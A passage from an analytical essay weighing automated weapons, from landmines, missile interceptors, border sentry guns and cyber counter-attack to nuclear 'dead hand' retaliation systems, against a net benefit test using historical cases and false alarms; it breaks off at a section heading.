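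Critics reply that armies rarely keep to their plans for careful use once war starts. A government may intend to fence and map its minefields, but retreating soldiers lay mines in a hurry, and Ukraine now drops some of its mines from drones. Landmine Monitor (2025) quotes its ban policy editor, Mark Hiznay, who warned that clearing such land can take decades and that there will be new victims long after the conflict. The critics also fear that a ban will protect nobody if states abandon it when they feel threatened. They point to Lebanon, which joined the ban during a conflict.

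By late 2026 the withdrawals had begun to affect production. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have said it might deploy them along its borders and export them to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

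### Delay and deterrence

There is fairly good evidence that mines delay an army. Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and military analysts told Reuters that mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances (*Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2025). But the Russian mines did not deter Ukraine from attacking, although it knew about them. The 1996 Red Cross study *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* examined 26 conflicts and found little support for the claim that anti-personnel mines were indispensable.

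It is harder to establish whether mines deter invasions, because nobody can count the invasions that didn't happen. The border between North and South Korea is full of mines, and the North hasn't invaded since 1953, but large armies and an American guarantee also protect the South. In principle, the delay that mines cause can deter by denial, as in the example of the town, if the attacker needs a quick victory and believes the mines will prevent one.

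Suppose, for illustration, that an invasion would kill 50,000 people, and that mines laid to resist it would kill 1,000 civilians over the following decades. If the mines only delay the invader, they must save at least 1,000 lives during the war to offset those deaths. If they deter invasion, they need only reduce its probability by about a fiftieth, for example from 1% a year to 0.98%.

That threshold is low, which makes the governments' position look reasonable, but the mines have to be compared with the best alternative. A government could stay in the treaty and still use anti-vehicle mines, remotely fired charges, drones and artillery. Anti-personnel mines would have to reduce the chance of invasion by a further fiftieth on top of all these, and nobody can measure an effect that small.

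The test also has to include people in other countries. If the mines cut the chance of invasion from 1% to 0.95%, they save about 15 lives a year after subtracting the civilians they kill. Mines and leftover explosives killed almost 2,000 people worldwide in 2025. If the withdrawals weakened the ban enough to raise that toll by 1%, the 20 extra deaths a year would outweigh the 15 lives saved. A rise that large could easily happen if Poland exports its mines, but it might not if the five countries keep theirs in storage and no other country leaves the ban. Neither the governments nor their critics have shown whether the mines pass the test.

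### What makes a device easier to defend

| | East German guns and mines | California's fences | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A restricted zone in which soldiers worked | Two other fences | Often none |
| Warning | The state denied having the SM-70 | Signs, and notice to each prisoner | Unreliable, and useless to small children |
| Lifespan | Until soldiers removed them | Until staff switch off the current | Often decades |
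| Accuracy | Soldiers were 40% of those whom mines injured | Anything that touches the fence, including birds | Mostly civilian casualties |
| Right to do the deterred act | Yes, to leave the country | Usually none | None for an invader, but farmers may use their land |

Whether people have a right to do what the device deters matters most, because nothing else in the table can make up for violating that right. Suppose California put a fence like Calipatria's along the Nevada border to stop residents from moving away, with a sign every ten feet. It would be as accurate and as well marked as the one at Calipatria, but it would be monstrous because residents have a right to leave. For the same reason, adding the sensors used on armed sentry robots would not have justified the SM-70.

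When the people a device is meant to stop have no right to go ahead, the other features can partly replace one another. The electrified prison fence, like a mine, would harm a lost child as readily as an escaping murderer, but the outer fence keeps the child away. If California replaced the electrified fence with mines buried between the two outer fences, the public would be nearly as safe, though guards could no longer switch off the danger to rescue someone. Enclosure and warning also have to last as long as the device does, so a wooden sign that rots after ten years is inadequate for a mine that works for fifty.

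So the countries that left the treaty could still make their mines much easier to justify by keeping them in warehouses, where they endanger hardly anyone, or in fenced and mapped strips that soldiers patrol. A mine in such a strip is a little like the fence at Calipatria. A mine that a drone drops onto farmland has no fence or warning sign, and it may still be there when farmers return.

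## Automated missile defence, armed sentries and cyber counter-attack

A landmine harms only people who come close to it. Other automated weapons respond at a distance, and the danger they pose to third parties depends largely on what the response hits. A missile interceptor hits the attacking missile, an armed sentry hits a person crossing a border, and a cyber counter-attack hits a computer that may belong to a third party anywhere in the world.

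### Missile defence

A warship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 80 seconds if it flies at just under the speed of sound, or about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile and launch an interceptor, and may have to do the same for ten other missiles.

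Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, has several modes for this reason. In most of them a sailor approves each shot, but in the most automatic one the ship fires at anything that meets criteria the captain set in advance, unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. A soldier normally confirms each launch, but rockets from Gaza reach the town of Sderot in about 15 seconds, so he can do little except trust the calculation.

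All three systems deter by denial, though the deterrent effect may be weak. Hamas has fired thousands of rockets at Israel since Iron Dome entered service in 2011. But Iron Dome has saved lives anyway, so an interceptor, unlike the missile computer, can pass the net benefit test even if it never deters anyone.

Interceptors still endanger third parties. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the only person seriously injured in Israel was a seven-year-old Bedouin girl, who was struck by falling fragments. Letting the missiles land would have hurt far more people. The greater danger is that an interceptor will destroy something that is not a missile.

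### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile shot it down, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British inquiry published in 2004 found several causes. The computer's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, and the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so its operators couldn't easily find out what other units were seeing. The operators had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and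 the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

A human approved that shot, but apparently not the one that killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot, on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), interference between Patriot radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer told a battery to ready its launchers. He didn't order it to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

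The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that allied aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units. This created millions of chances for the system to mistake a friendly plane for a threat, so even a tiny error rate was likely to result in a death. The board thought such automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

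Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war and probably destroyed all of them. In 1991 a single Iraqi missile had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, so the Patriots of 2003 may well have saved more people than they killed. But the army would have done better to keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles and make crews wait for a second opinion on anything that might be a plane. That would have protected the troops almost as well and might have saved Main and Williams, though it might not have saved White, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

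Human control does not always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

Whether automatic mode passes the net benefit test depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose it raises a ship's chance of stopping an attack from 70% to 90%, a successful attack kills 50 sailors, and a mistake destroys an airliner carrying 200 people. If the chance of an attack is 1% a month, automatic mode saves 0.1 lives a month on average (1% × 20% × 50), so it passes if it destroys an airliner less than once in 2,000 months. In peacetime, with a 0.001% chance of an attack each month, the limit is once in two million months. A captain who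 was right to use automatic mode in a war could therefore be reckless to leave it on afterwards.

### How automatic Golden Dome will be

This supports letting operators change the level of automation, as the United States plans to do in Golden Dome, its programme to defend the whole country against missiles. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that a first stage, meant to stop limited attacks such as one by a rogue state, is due by 2028 and the full version by 2035.

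Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in August 2025 that Golden Dome's command and control would have to work without any human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Others expected people to keep a supervisory role, including Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who wanted to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (Defense One, 2025). His company has since won a contract to develop a prototype interceptor for the programme.

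General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", as reported in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. In September he added that humans could stay in the loop for everything in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerated.

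By late 2026 the programme had decided that fully automatic engagement should be an option, but it hadn't explained publicly who may select it or when. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system must refuse, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. They strongly support Golden Dome but found that its contracts had so far paid for interceptors, spacecraft and launches, not for the rules connecting a sensor to a weapon.

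They want the government to write those rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can sound a warning within seconds of a radar detection with no human involved. It's a good model for preparation, but a false interception destroys whatever was flying, which is worse than sending people to a shelter unnecessarily.

The most worrying mistakes would involve interceptors in orbit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that one of these might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That early in a flight, it can be hard to tell where a rocket is going or what it carries. A Patriot's mistakes happen near the people it defends, but an orbital interceptor might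 destroy a Chinese rocket carrying astronauts near China, and the Chinese government might take this for the start of a war. Governments usually announce such launches, but this would help only if the system acted on the announcement.

The United States may never build these interceptors. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reported in May that they were no longer an intrinsic part of the programme. Twelve companies are developing prototypes, and by August all the competitors had got through the first of four tests, but Defense Daily quotes Guetlein as saying he will decide on production only after the last. There is a good case that short-range automatic defence in wartime passes the net benefit test. Nobody has shown that automatic defence from orbit passes it, because nobody can yet estimate the chance of a mistake.

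### Armed sentries

South Korea has about 250 kilometres of border to watch and a shrinking supply of conscripts. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and heat sensors that can detect and track people, challenge them through a loudspeaker, and shoot. The army later tested it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

Accounts conflict on how much the gun could do alone. In 2007 one of its engineers told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine added that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could shoot without human approval. In 2010 a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically. The army has officially maintained that a soldier gives the order. DoDAAM, the maker of a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the gun's original version could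 fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before it will shoot.

Israel began putting remotely controlled machine guns in towers along the Gaza boundary in 2008. Soldiers in a control room watch the camera feeds, aim the guns and fire them. The Israeli army reportedly hoped to automate more of this eventually, but as officially used, the guns are approved systems. Hamas exposed their main weakness on 7 October 2023 by using small drones to drop explosives on cameras and guns along the boundary before its fighters came through. An automatic gun might have kept working after losing contact with its control room, but not after a direct hit.

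The argument from speed hardly applies to these guns. A man running at four metres a second needs more than two minutes to cover 500 metres, and the guns' sensors can detect him from much further away. An operator has time to look at him, shout a warning and ask a superior what to do.

People also cross the border for reasons other than attack. In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. In June 2024 groups of North Korean soldiers, some carrying tools, crossed the line several times and went back when the South Koreans fired warning shots. The South's military said they had probably crossed by mistake. An automatic gun set to shoot anyone who crossed would have killed the defector, even though the South welcomes defections, and might have started a battle over the accidental crossings.

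Suppose that removing the operator lets the guns stop one extra infiltrator every ten years, who would have killed five people. Suppose also that one harmless person enters their field of fire every year. An operator who recognised all of these harmless people would save ten lives over the same period, so automation fails the test unless the guns can recognise at least half of them without her. Automation might still save salaries, but one operator can watch several guns, so the savings are probably small. An invasion might be an exception, when hundreds of soldiers are crossing at once and civilians have left the area, although some of the soldiers might be trying to surrender.

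More recent automatic guns are mostly for shooting drones. In 2025 Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a turret designed to find, track and shoot down attack drones with almost no human involvement. The American company Allen Control Systems makes a similar gun called Bullfrog, which it says could be fully autonomous but has offered with a human approving each shot. These guns are much easier to justify than the border guns because their targets move fast and have nobody inside. Their bullets can still do harm where they land, so a turret beside an airport needs tighter limits than one in an empty field. A gun that can track a drone could also probably track a pedestrian after a software change, so a government that buys one for its border should say what the gun is allowed to shoot.

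### Counter-attack in cyberspace

An armed sentry's sensors can detect the person it shoots, but a cyber counter-attack system often cannot observe the attacker directly, because people who attack computer networks usually work through machines they have taken over without the owners' knowledge. The attack may appear to come from a hospital in a third country, for example, and a system that strikes back at the apparent source will damage the hospital.

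In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would look for patterns in internet traffic that suggested a foreign attack, block the attack, and strike back with no human involved. He worried that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and that the United States would then hit a Russian hospital. He also objected that the programme would have to monitor nearly all private communications entering the country. The agency didn't comment, and there is no public evidence that MonsterMind ever went into operation.

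The best-developed argument for striking back concerns private firms. In *Hacking Back*, Kesan and Majuca modelled a contest in which a hacker decides whether to attack and a firm then decides whether to sue, counter-attack or just recover what it can. If the police are effective enough, nobody attacks and the firm needs no other remedy. If the police are ineffective, the threat of a counter-attack can deter some hackers, and a counter-attack can limit the damage from an attack already under way. Kesan and Majuca found that allowing counter-attacks generally leaves society better off or no worse off, even though they counted damage to the hacker's own computers as a loss, which Alexander would discount.

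The result holds only if the harm prevented exceeds the harm to innocent people, other remedies are ineffective or impractical, and the firm has a high chance of hitting the right computer. The firm must also use no more force than it needs and pay for any damage to third parties.

In the model, the firm gains on average from a counter-attack only if its chance of hitting the hacker is above *d*/(*h* + *d*), where *h* is the damage that a successful counter-attack prevents and *d* is the damage to third parties if it hits the wrong target. This leaves out the cost of tracing the attack. If the firm would save $2 million by hitting the hacker and do $8 million of damage by hitting the wrong target, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

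Liability makes the firm respect this threshold. If nine out of ten victims never sue, perhaps because they don't know who damaged their systems, the firm expects to pay only $800,000 for a miss and will strike when it is only 29% sure. Kesan and Majuca recognise this problem, and it is much worse for states. A foreign hospital usually can't sue the American government in its local courts, because foreign states have immunity there, and an intelligence agency may never admit responsibility. So their argument for private counter-attack doesn't apply to MonsterMind unless the government finds some other way to make itself pay for its mistakes.

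Critics think even private counter-attack is too dangerous. Orin Kerr argued that counter-attacks will often hit innocent people because attackers can conceal themselves so easily. Neal Katyal objected that self-help favours the rich and weakens the ties between people online. Kenneth Himma pointed out that a strike on a network of hijacked computers could disrupt a life-support machine and kill a patient. Kesan and Majuca answered Himma by asking whether it is wrong to drive a car because of a remote chance of hitting somebody.

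I think the comparison with driving fails

 because no enemy chooses which pedestrians step into the road.

A cyber attacker who knows that the defender strikes back automatically can route the attack through a hospital to make the defender hold back, or through a rival power's military network to start a fight between the defender and that rival. Engineers therefore can't measure a fixed chance of hitting the right target in advance, because the attacker will try to lower it. A human analyst can at least question whether a hospital is the real source of an attack on a power station.

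The model also ends once the firm has acted, whereas states can respond. A government whose hospital has just been knocked offline may retaliate against the country responsible. If that country's response is also automatic, the two systems could exchange several attacks before anyone in either government knew about the first.

Hoffman and Nyikos (2018), in *Governing Private Sector Self-Help in Cyberspace*, look for a position between a ban and a general permission, partly by comparing digital defences with electric fences. They would forbid private firms to carry out destructive counter-attacks, expect them to take basic precautions first, and allow low-risk measures such as hidden beacons that help to trace stolen files. They also note that companies may pass the risk on to third parties who don't know about it. People near a well-marked fence, by contrast, can see the risk.

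The best alternative to a counter-attack is usually to block the attack. Suppose blocking would prevent $1.9 million of the $2 million in damage. A counter-attack would then add only $100,000 of benefit, and the defender would need to be about 99% sure of its target. Blocking can also hurt innocent people, for example by cutting off a hospital's ordinary traffic, but the defender can usually lift the block in minutes. So automatic blocking probably passes the test, but automatic retaliation probably fails unless blocking is useless and the source is certain. A state might sometimes have to disable an attacker's computers to stop a disaster, but an official could normally make that decision while the block is in place.

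### Rules on human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, treats these three uses differently. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that fire at objects to protect a ship or base from sudden or massed attacks, which covers much of what Aegis and Patriot do. But a gun that chose human targets by itself would need the review. The directive does not cover cyber operations.

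Michael told the Senate in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", but the June presidential memorandum's deadline for a new version passed in early September, apparently without one being published. The military has, however, revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If he meant that a human approves each one, this is hard to reconcile with Golden Dome's fully automatic setting.

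Congress might fix some of this in law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. It would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement. But a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the bill was still unfinished in early December, when the Pentagon set out its timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

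A legal requirement could matter, because the Pentagon doesn't reliably follow its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects in 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Monitoring is how a military would discover that a system makes more mistakes than its builders expected. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

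International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. For more than a decade, the main forum for talks on them has been the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, and the convention works by consensus. Under existing law, anyone using an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, according to Anews' *Why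 is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would fit the net benefit test fairly well. Most missile defences could continue under limits, while the automatic modes of the border guns would be illegal. The ban on targeting people might be too strict in the rare case of a massed invasion across empty ground, but an exception for that case would be easy to abuse.

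Cyber counter-attack may also fall outside these rules, because the talks are about conventional weapons. A government that automated it would still have to respect other countries' sovereignty and, in wartime, hospitals' legal protection. But it could probably build the system in secret, and a hospital hit by the system might never find out who had attacked it.

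## Automated nuclear retaliation

The launch computer discussed so far is imaginary. The closest known real system is Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles launched from submarines or West Germany could kill them within minutes, before they had ordered a response. They wanted to be sure that their own missiles would launch anyway.

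### How Perimeter worked

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it. He later described it to two journalists, David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand* and Nicholas Thompson for *Wired*, both in 2009. By these accounts, the system worked in six steps.

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. At other times it cannot start a launch.
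2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communication links to the leadership still work.
4. If the links work, it leaves the decision to the leaders.
5. If the links are dead, it treats the leaders as dead too and passes launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

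Sources disagree about the officers' role. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because it hands the decision to another person, but *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published by Reader Supported News, describes all the remaining missiles launching once the sensors detect an attack. Yarynich's account is probably more reliable because he had worked on the system. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. This evidence is testimony rather than documents, though, and it describes the system of the 1980s. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither explained what had changed.

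The officers could prevent a launch against the wrong country. Suppose terrorists had destroyed Moscow with a smuggled bomb during a crisis with the United States. The sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion and the leaders would have been silent, so an automatic system would have launched at the United States even though it had not attacked. Officers in a bunker might at least have wondered why the Americans would attack only one city.

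Yarynich thought that Perimeter made an accidental war less likely. A leader who saw missiles on radar and expected to die within ten minutes would be under great pressure to launch before he knew whether the warning was real. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. The system also responded to explosions on the ground rather than to radar or satellite warnings, so a false warning alone could not trigger it.

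If that was its purpose, it is less puzzling that the Soviet government kept it secret. A secret system can't deter an enemy, but it can still calm the leaders who know about it.

### The case for an American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile about 15. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and added that stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

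They considered three ways out of this. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as land-based missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it responded. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could put its own fast missiles near Russia and China, so that they would be equally frightened and might agree to arms control. The fourth option was to let artificial intelligence detect the attack, select a response the president had already approved, and direct the missiles. They presented this as something the country might need, not as a finished plan, and admitted that such a system could not learn by experience, as a Go program does over millions of games, because nobody can fight a nuclear war repeatedly.

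About five years later, they gave a fuller design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only process warnings faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so. The system would then match any attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself.

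The best part of this argument is about the pressure on the president. A president would currently have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose a response, possibly while being rushed to a bunker, and Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents don't take part in the exercises that would prepare them. A choice made calmly in advance might well be better than one made in terror. But manual mode or rehearsals would also let a president choose calmly in advance, and automatic mode adds only that nobody can change the choice when the warning comes.

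Perimeter also responded only after nuclear explosions, whereas the American system would respond to incoming weapons and might mistake something else for them. Lowther and McGiffin would have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and would call in a human if the results differed. This precaution is sensible, but it undermines the case for automatic mode. An attack that damages sensors and cuts communications is likely to make the results differ, and the system would then need a human decision just when its designers thought there would be no time for one.

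### Submarines and delegated authority

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that the new weapons had changed much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives a president more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo threatens ports but can hardly reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could destroy Washington with little warning, but that was also true during the Cold War.

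Even if all the silos and bombers were destroyed, the United States would still have missile submarines hidden at sea. An enemy can't escape retaliation by destroying Washington quickly unless it can also find the submarines or stop anyone from sending them an order. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. The United States could also copy Britain, where each new prime minister writes letters telling missile submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

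A letter of last resort resembles a launch computer in that its author may be dead when it takes effect. But a submarine commander does not have to act before an incoming missile lands, so he can spend days listening for radio stations and trying to contact other ships before opening the letter.

A state can also preserve its ability to retaliate after losing its president by letting someone else give the order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The risk that a general might misuse this authority is a reason to require two officers to agree, and to delegate only when the president and the president's successors can't be reached. It is a weak reason to prefer a machine, because a machine could be hacked and would have no colleague to object.

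O'Brien also pointed out that a computer playing Go always has accurate data on where the stones are. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy would be feeding false information to satellites and other sensors, and might then start destroying them. A launch computer would have to determine whether a radar that stopped sending data had been bombed or had lost power. People would find that hard too, but they could telephone someone near the radar.

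Few people defend automated retaliation, even among those who favour a strong nuclear deterrent. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but concludes that taking people out of launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

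### Testing an automated threat

These replies would matter less if automation made an attack much less likely. Nobody can test that on real governments, but in January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz published three survey experiments conducted in Britain.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

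| Effect of automating the threat | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for attacking | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

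In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. The second study left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, because they might have exaggerated the contrast between the two threats. The effect on credibility remained after this change, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

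Because so few MPs were available, the third study showed each of them both versions in random order. Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to attack without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, which nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from an unprecedented machine.

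The experiments are good evidence that automation can make some people more cautious, but weaker evidence that it would prevent a nuclear attack. Participants knew that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince a sceptical enemy, and few governments would hand over their source code as proof. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that states would also have an incentive to bluff, claiming to have automated their missiles in order to get the benefit without the danger. A bluff might still work to some extent, because an enemy could fear the system without being sure it was real.

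People also had reason to doubt the threat in the experiments, since using nuclear weapons to keep Estonia could have led to Russia's own destruction. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own cities is much easier to believe, so automating it should add less. The effects were also modest. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported attacking, depending on the version they read, and a fall from 47% to 42% is about a tenth. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the net benefit test, a computer that prevented a tenth of attacks only broke even, before counting its mistakes.

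### When the aggressor has the machine

In the Estonian scenario, the automated threat protects a Russian invasion. If the threat works, NATO abandons an ally and Russia keeps what it has taken. NATO would have been entitled to defend Estonia, so the device, like the East German border guns, deters people from doing something they have a right to do.

This makes the benefit of automation harder to calculate. Preventing an attack is a benefit only if the attack would have done more harm than good, so a defender who installs a launch computer cannot simply count every attack it prevents. Here, the deterred attack would have freed a country. The aggressor could reply that his machine prevents a nuclear war by keeping NATO out. That may be true once the invasion has begun, but he might not have invaded without the machine, and the calculation should also include every later victim of the same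 tactic.

Some of this harm also counts against a defensive system if it helps to spread the method. Suppose a defender's computer would save an average of 20,000 lives a year, but its success encouraged an aggressor to build one. If that raised the annual chance of a conventional war that killed 500,000 people by 4 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody knows how likely such imitation is. But the temptation would be greatest for a government that was losing a conventional war, which is a bad time to give up control of its missiles.

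A democratic defender can't solve this by promising to use its own computer only for good purposes. It could reduce the temptation by making its forces hard to disable, as Schwartz and Horowitz recommend, and by practising how to respond to an automated threat. They also suggest announcing sanctions in advance against any state caught building such a system.

### Four false alarms

The test also depends on how often the computer would launch by mistake. Four well-known false alarms give some idea of the situations it would have to judge correctly.

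On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live computer. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations and learned within minutes that none had detected an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a good training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. A system with its own connection to each station might have detected the mismatch, but its designers would have had to foresee this kind of mistake.

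In June 1980 a faulty computer chip in the same warning network caused another false warning of a missile attack. The number of missiles reported kept changing, and bomber crews had started their engines before officers concluded that the figures made no sense.

In 1983, Soviet satellites apparently mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches, but Stanislav Petrov didn't believe the alarm. The satellites reported only five missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Ground radars showed none. He later described his decision as partly a guess, and a more obedient officer might have decided differently.

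On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, on a course that a missile from an American submarine could have taken. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and a few minutes later it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever came close to launching.

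Lowther and McGiffin rely on a rule the United States already uses, which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm a launch. In 1983, that rule would have stopped an automatic response, since the radars detected nothing. It would have been less useful in 1995, when there really was a rocket and a satellite might have confirmed it. The Russians needed the letter from Norway to know that the rocket was not an attack.

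The United States and Russia have operated missile-warning systems for a combined total of about 120 years. They have had four known serious false alarms in that time, an average of one every 30 years for each country, and there may have been others that neither has disclosed. Smaller false alarms are much more common. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that American commanders had to evaluate about 150 false alarms in 18 months.

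### How reliable the computer would have to be

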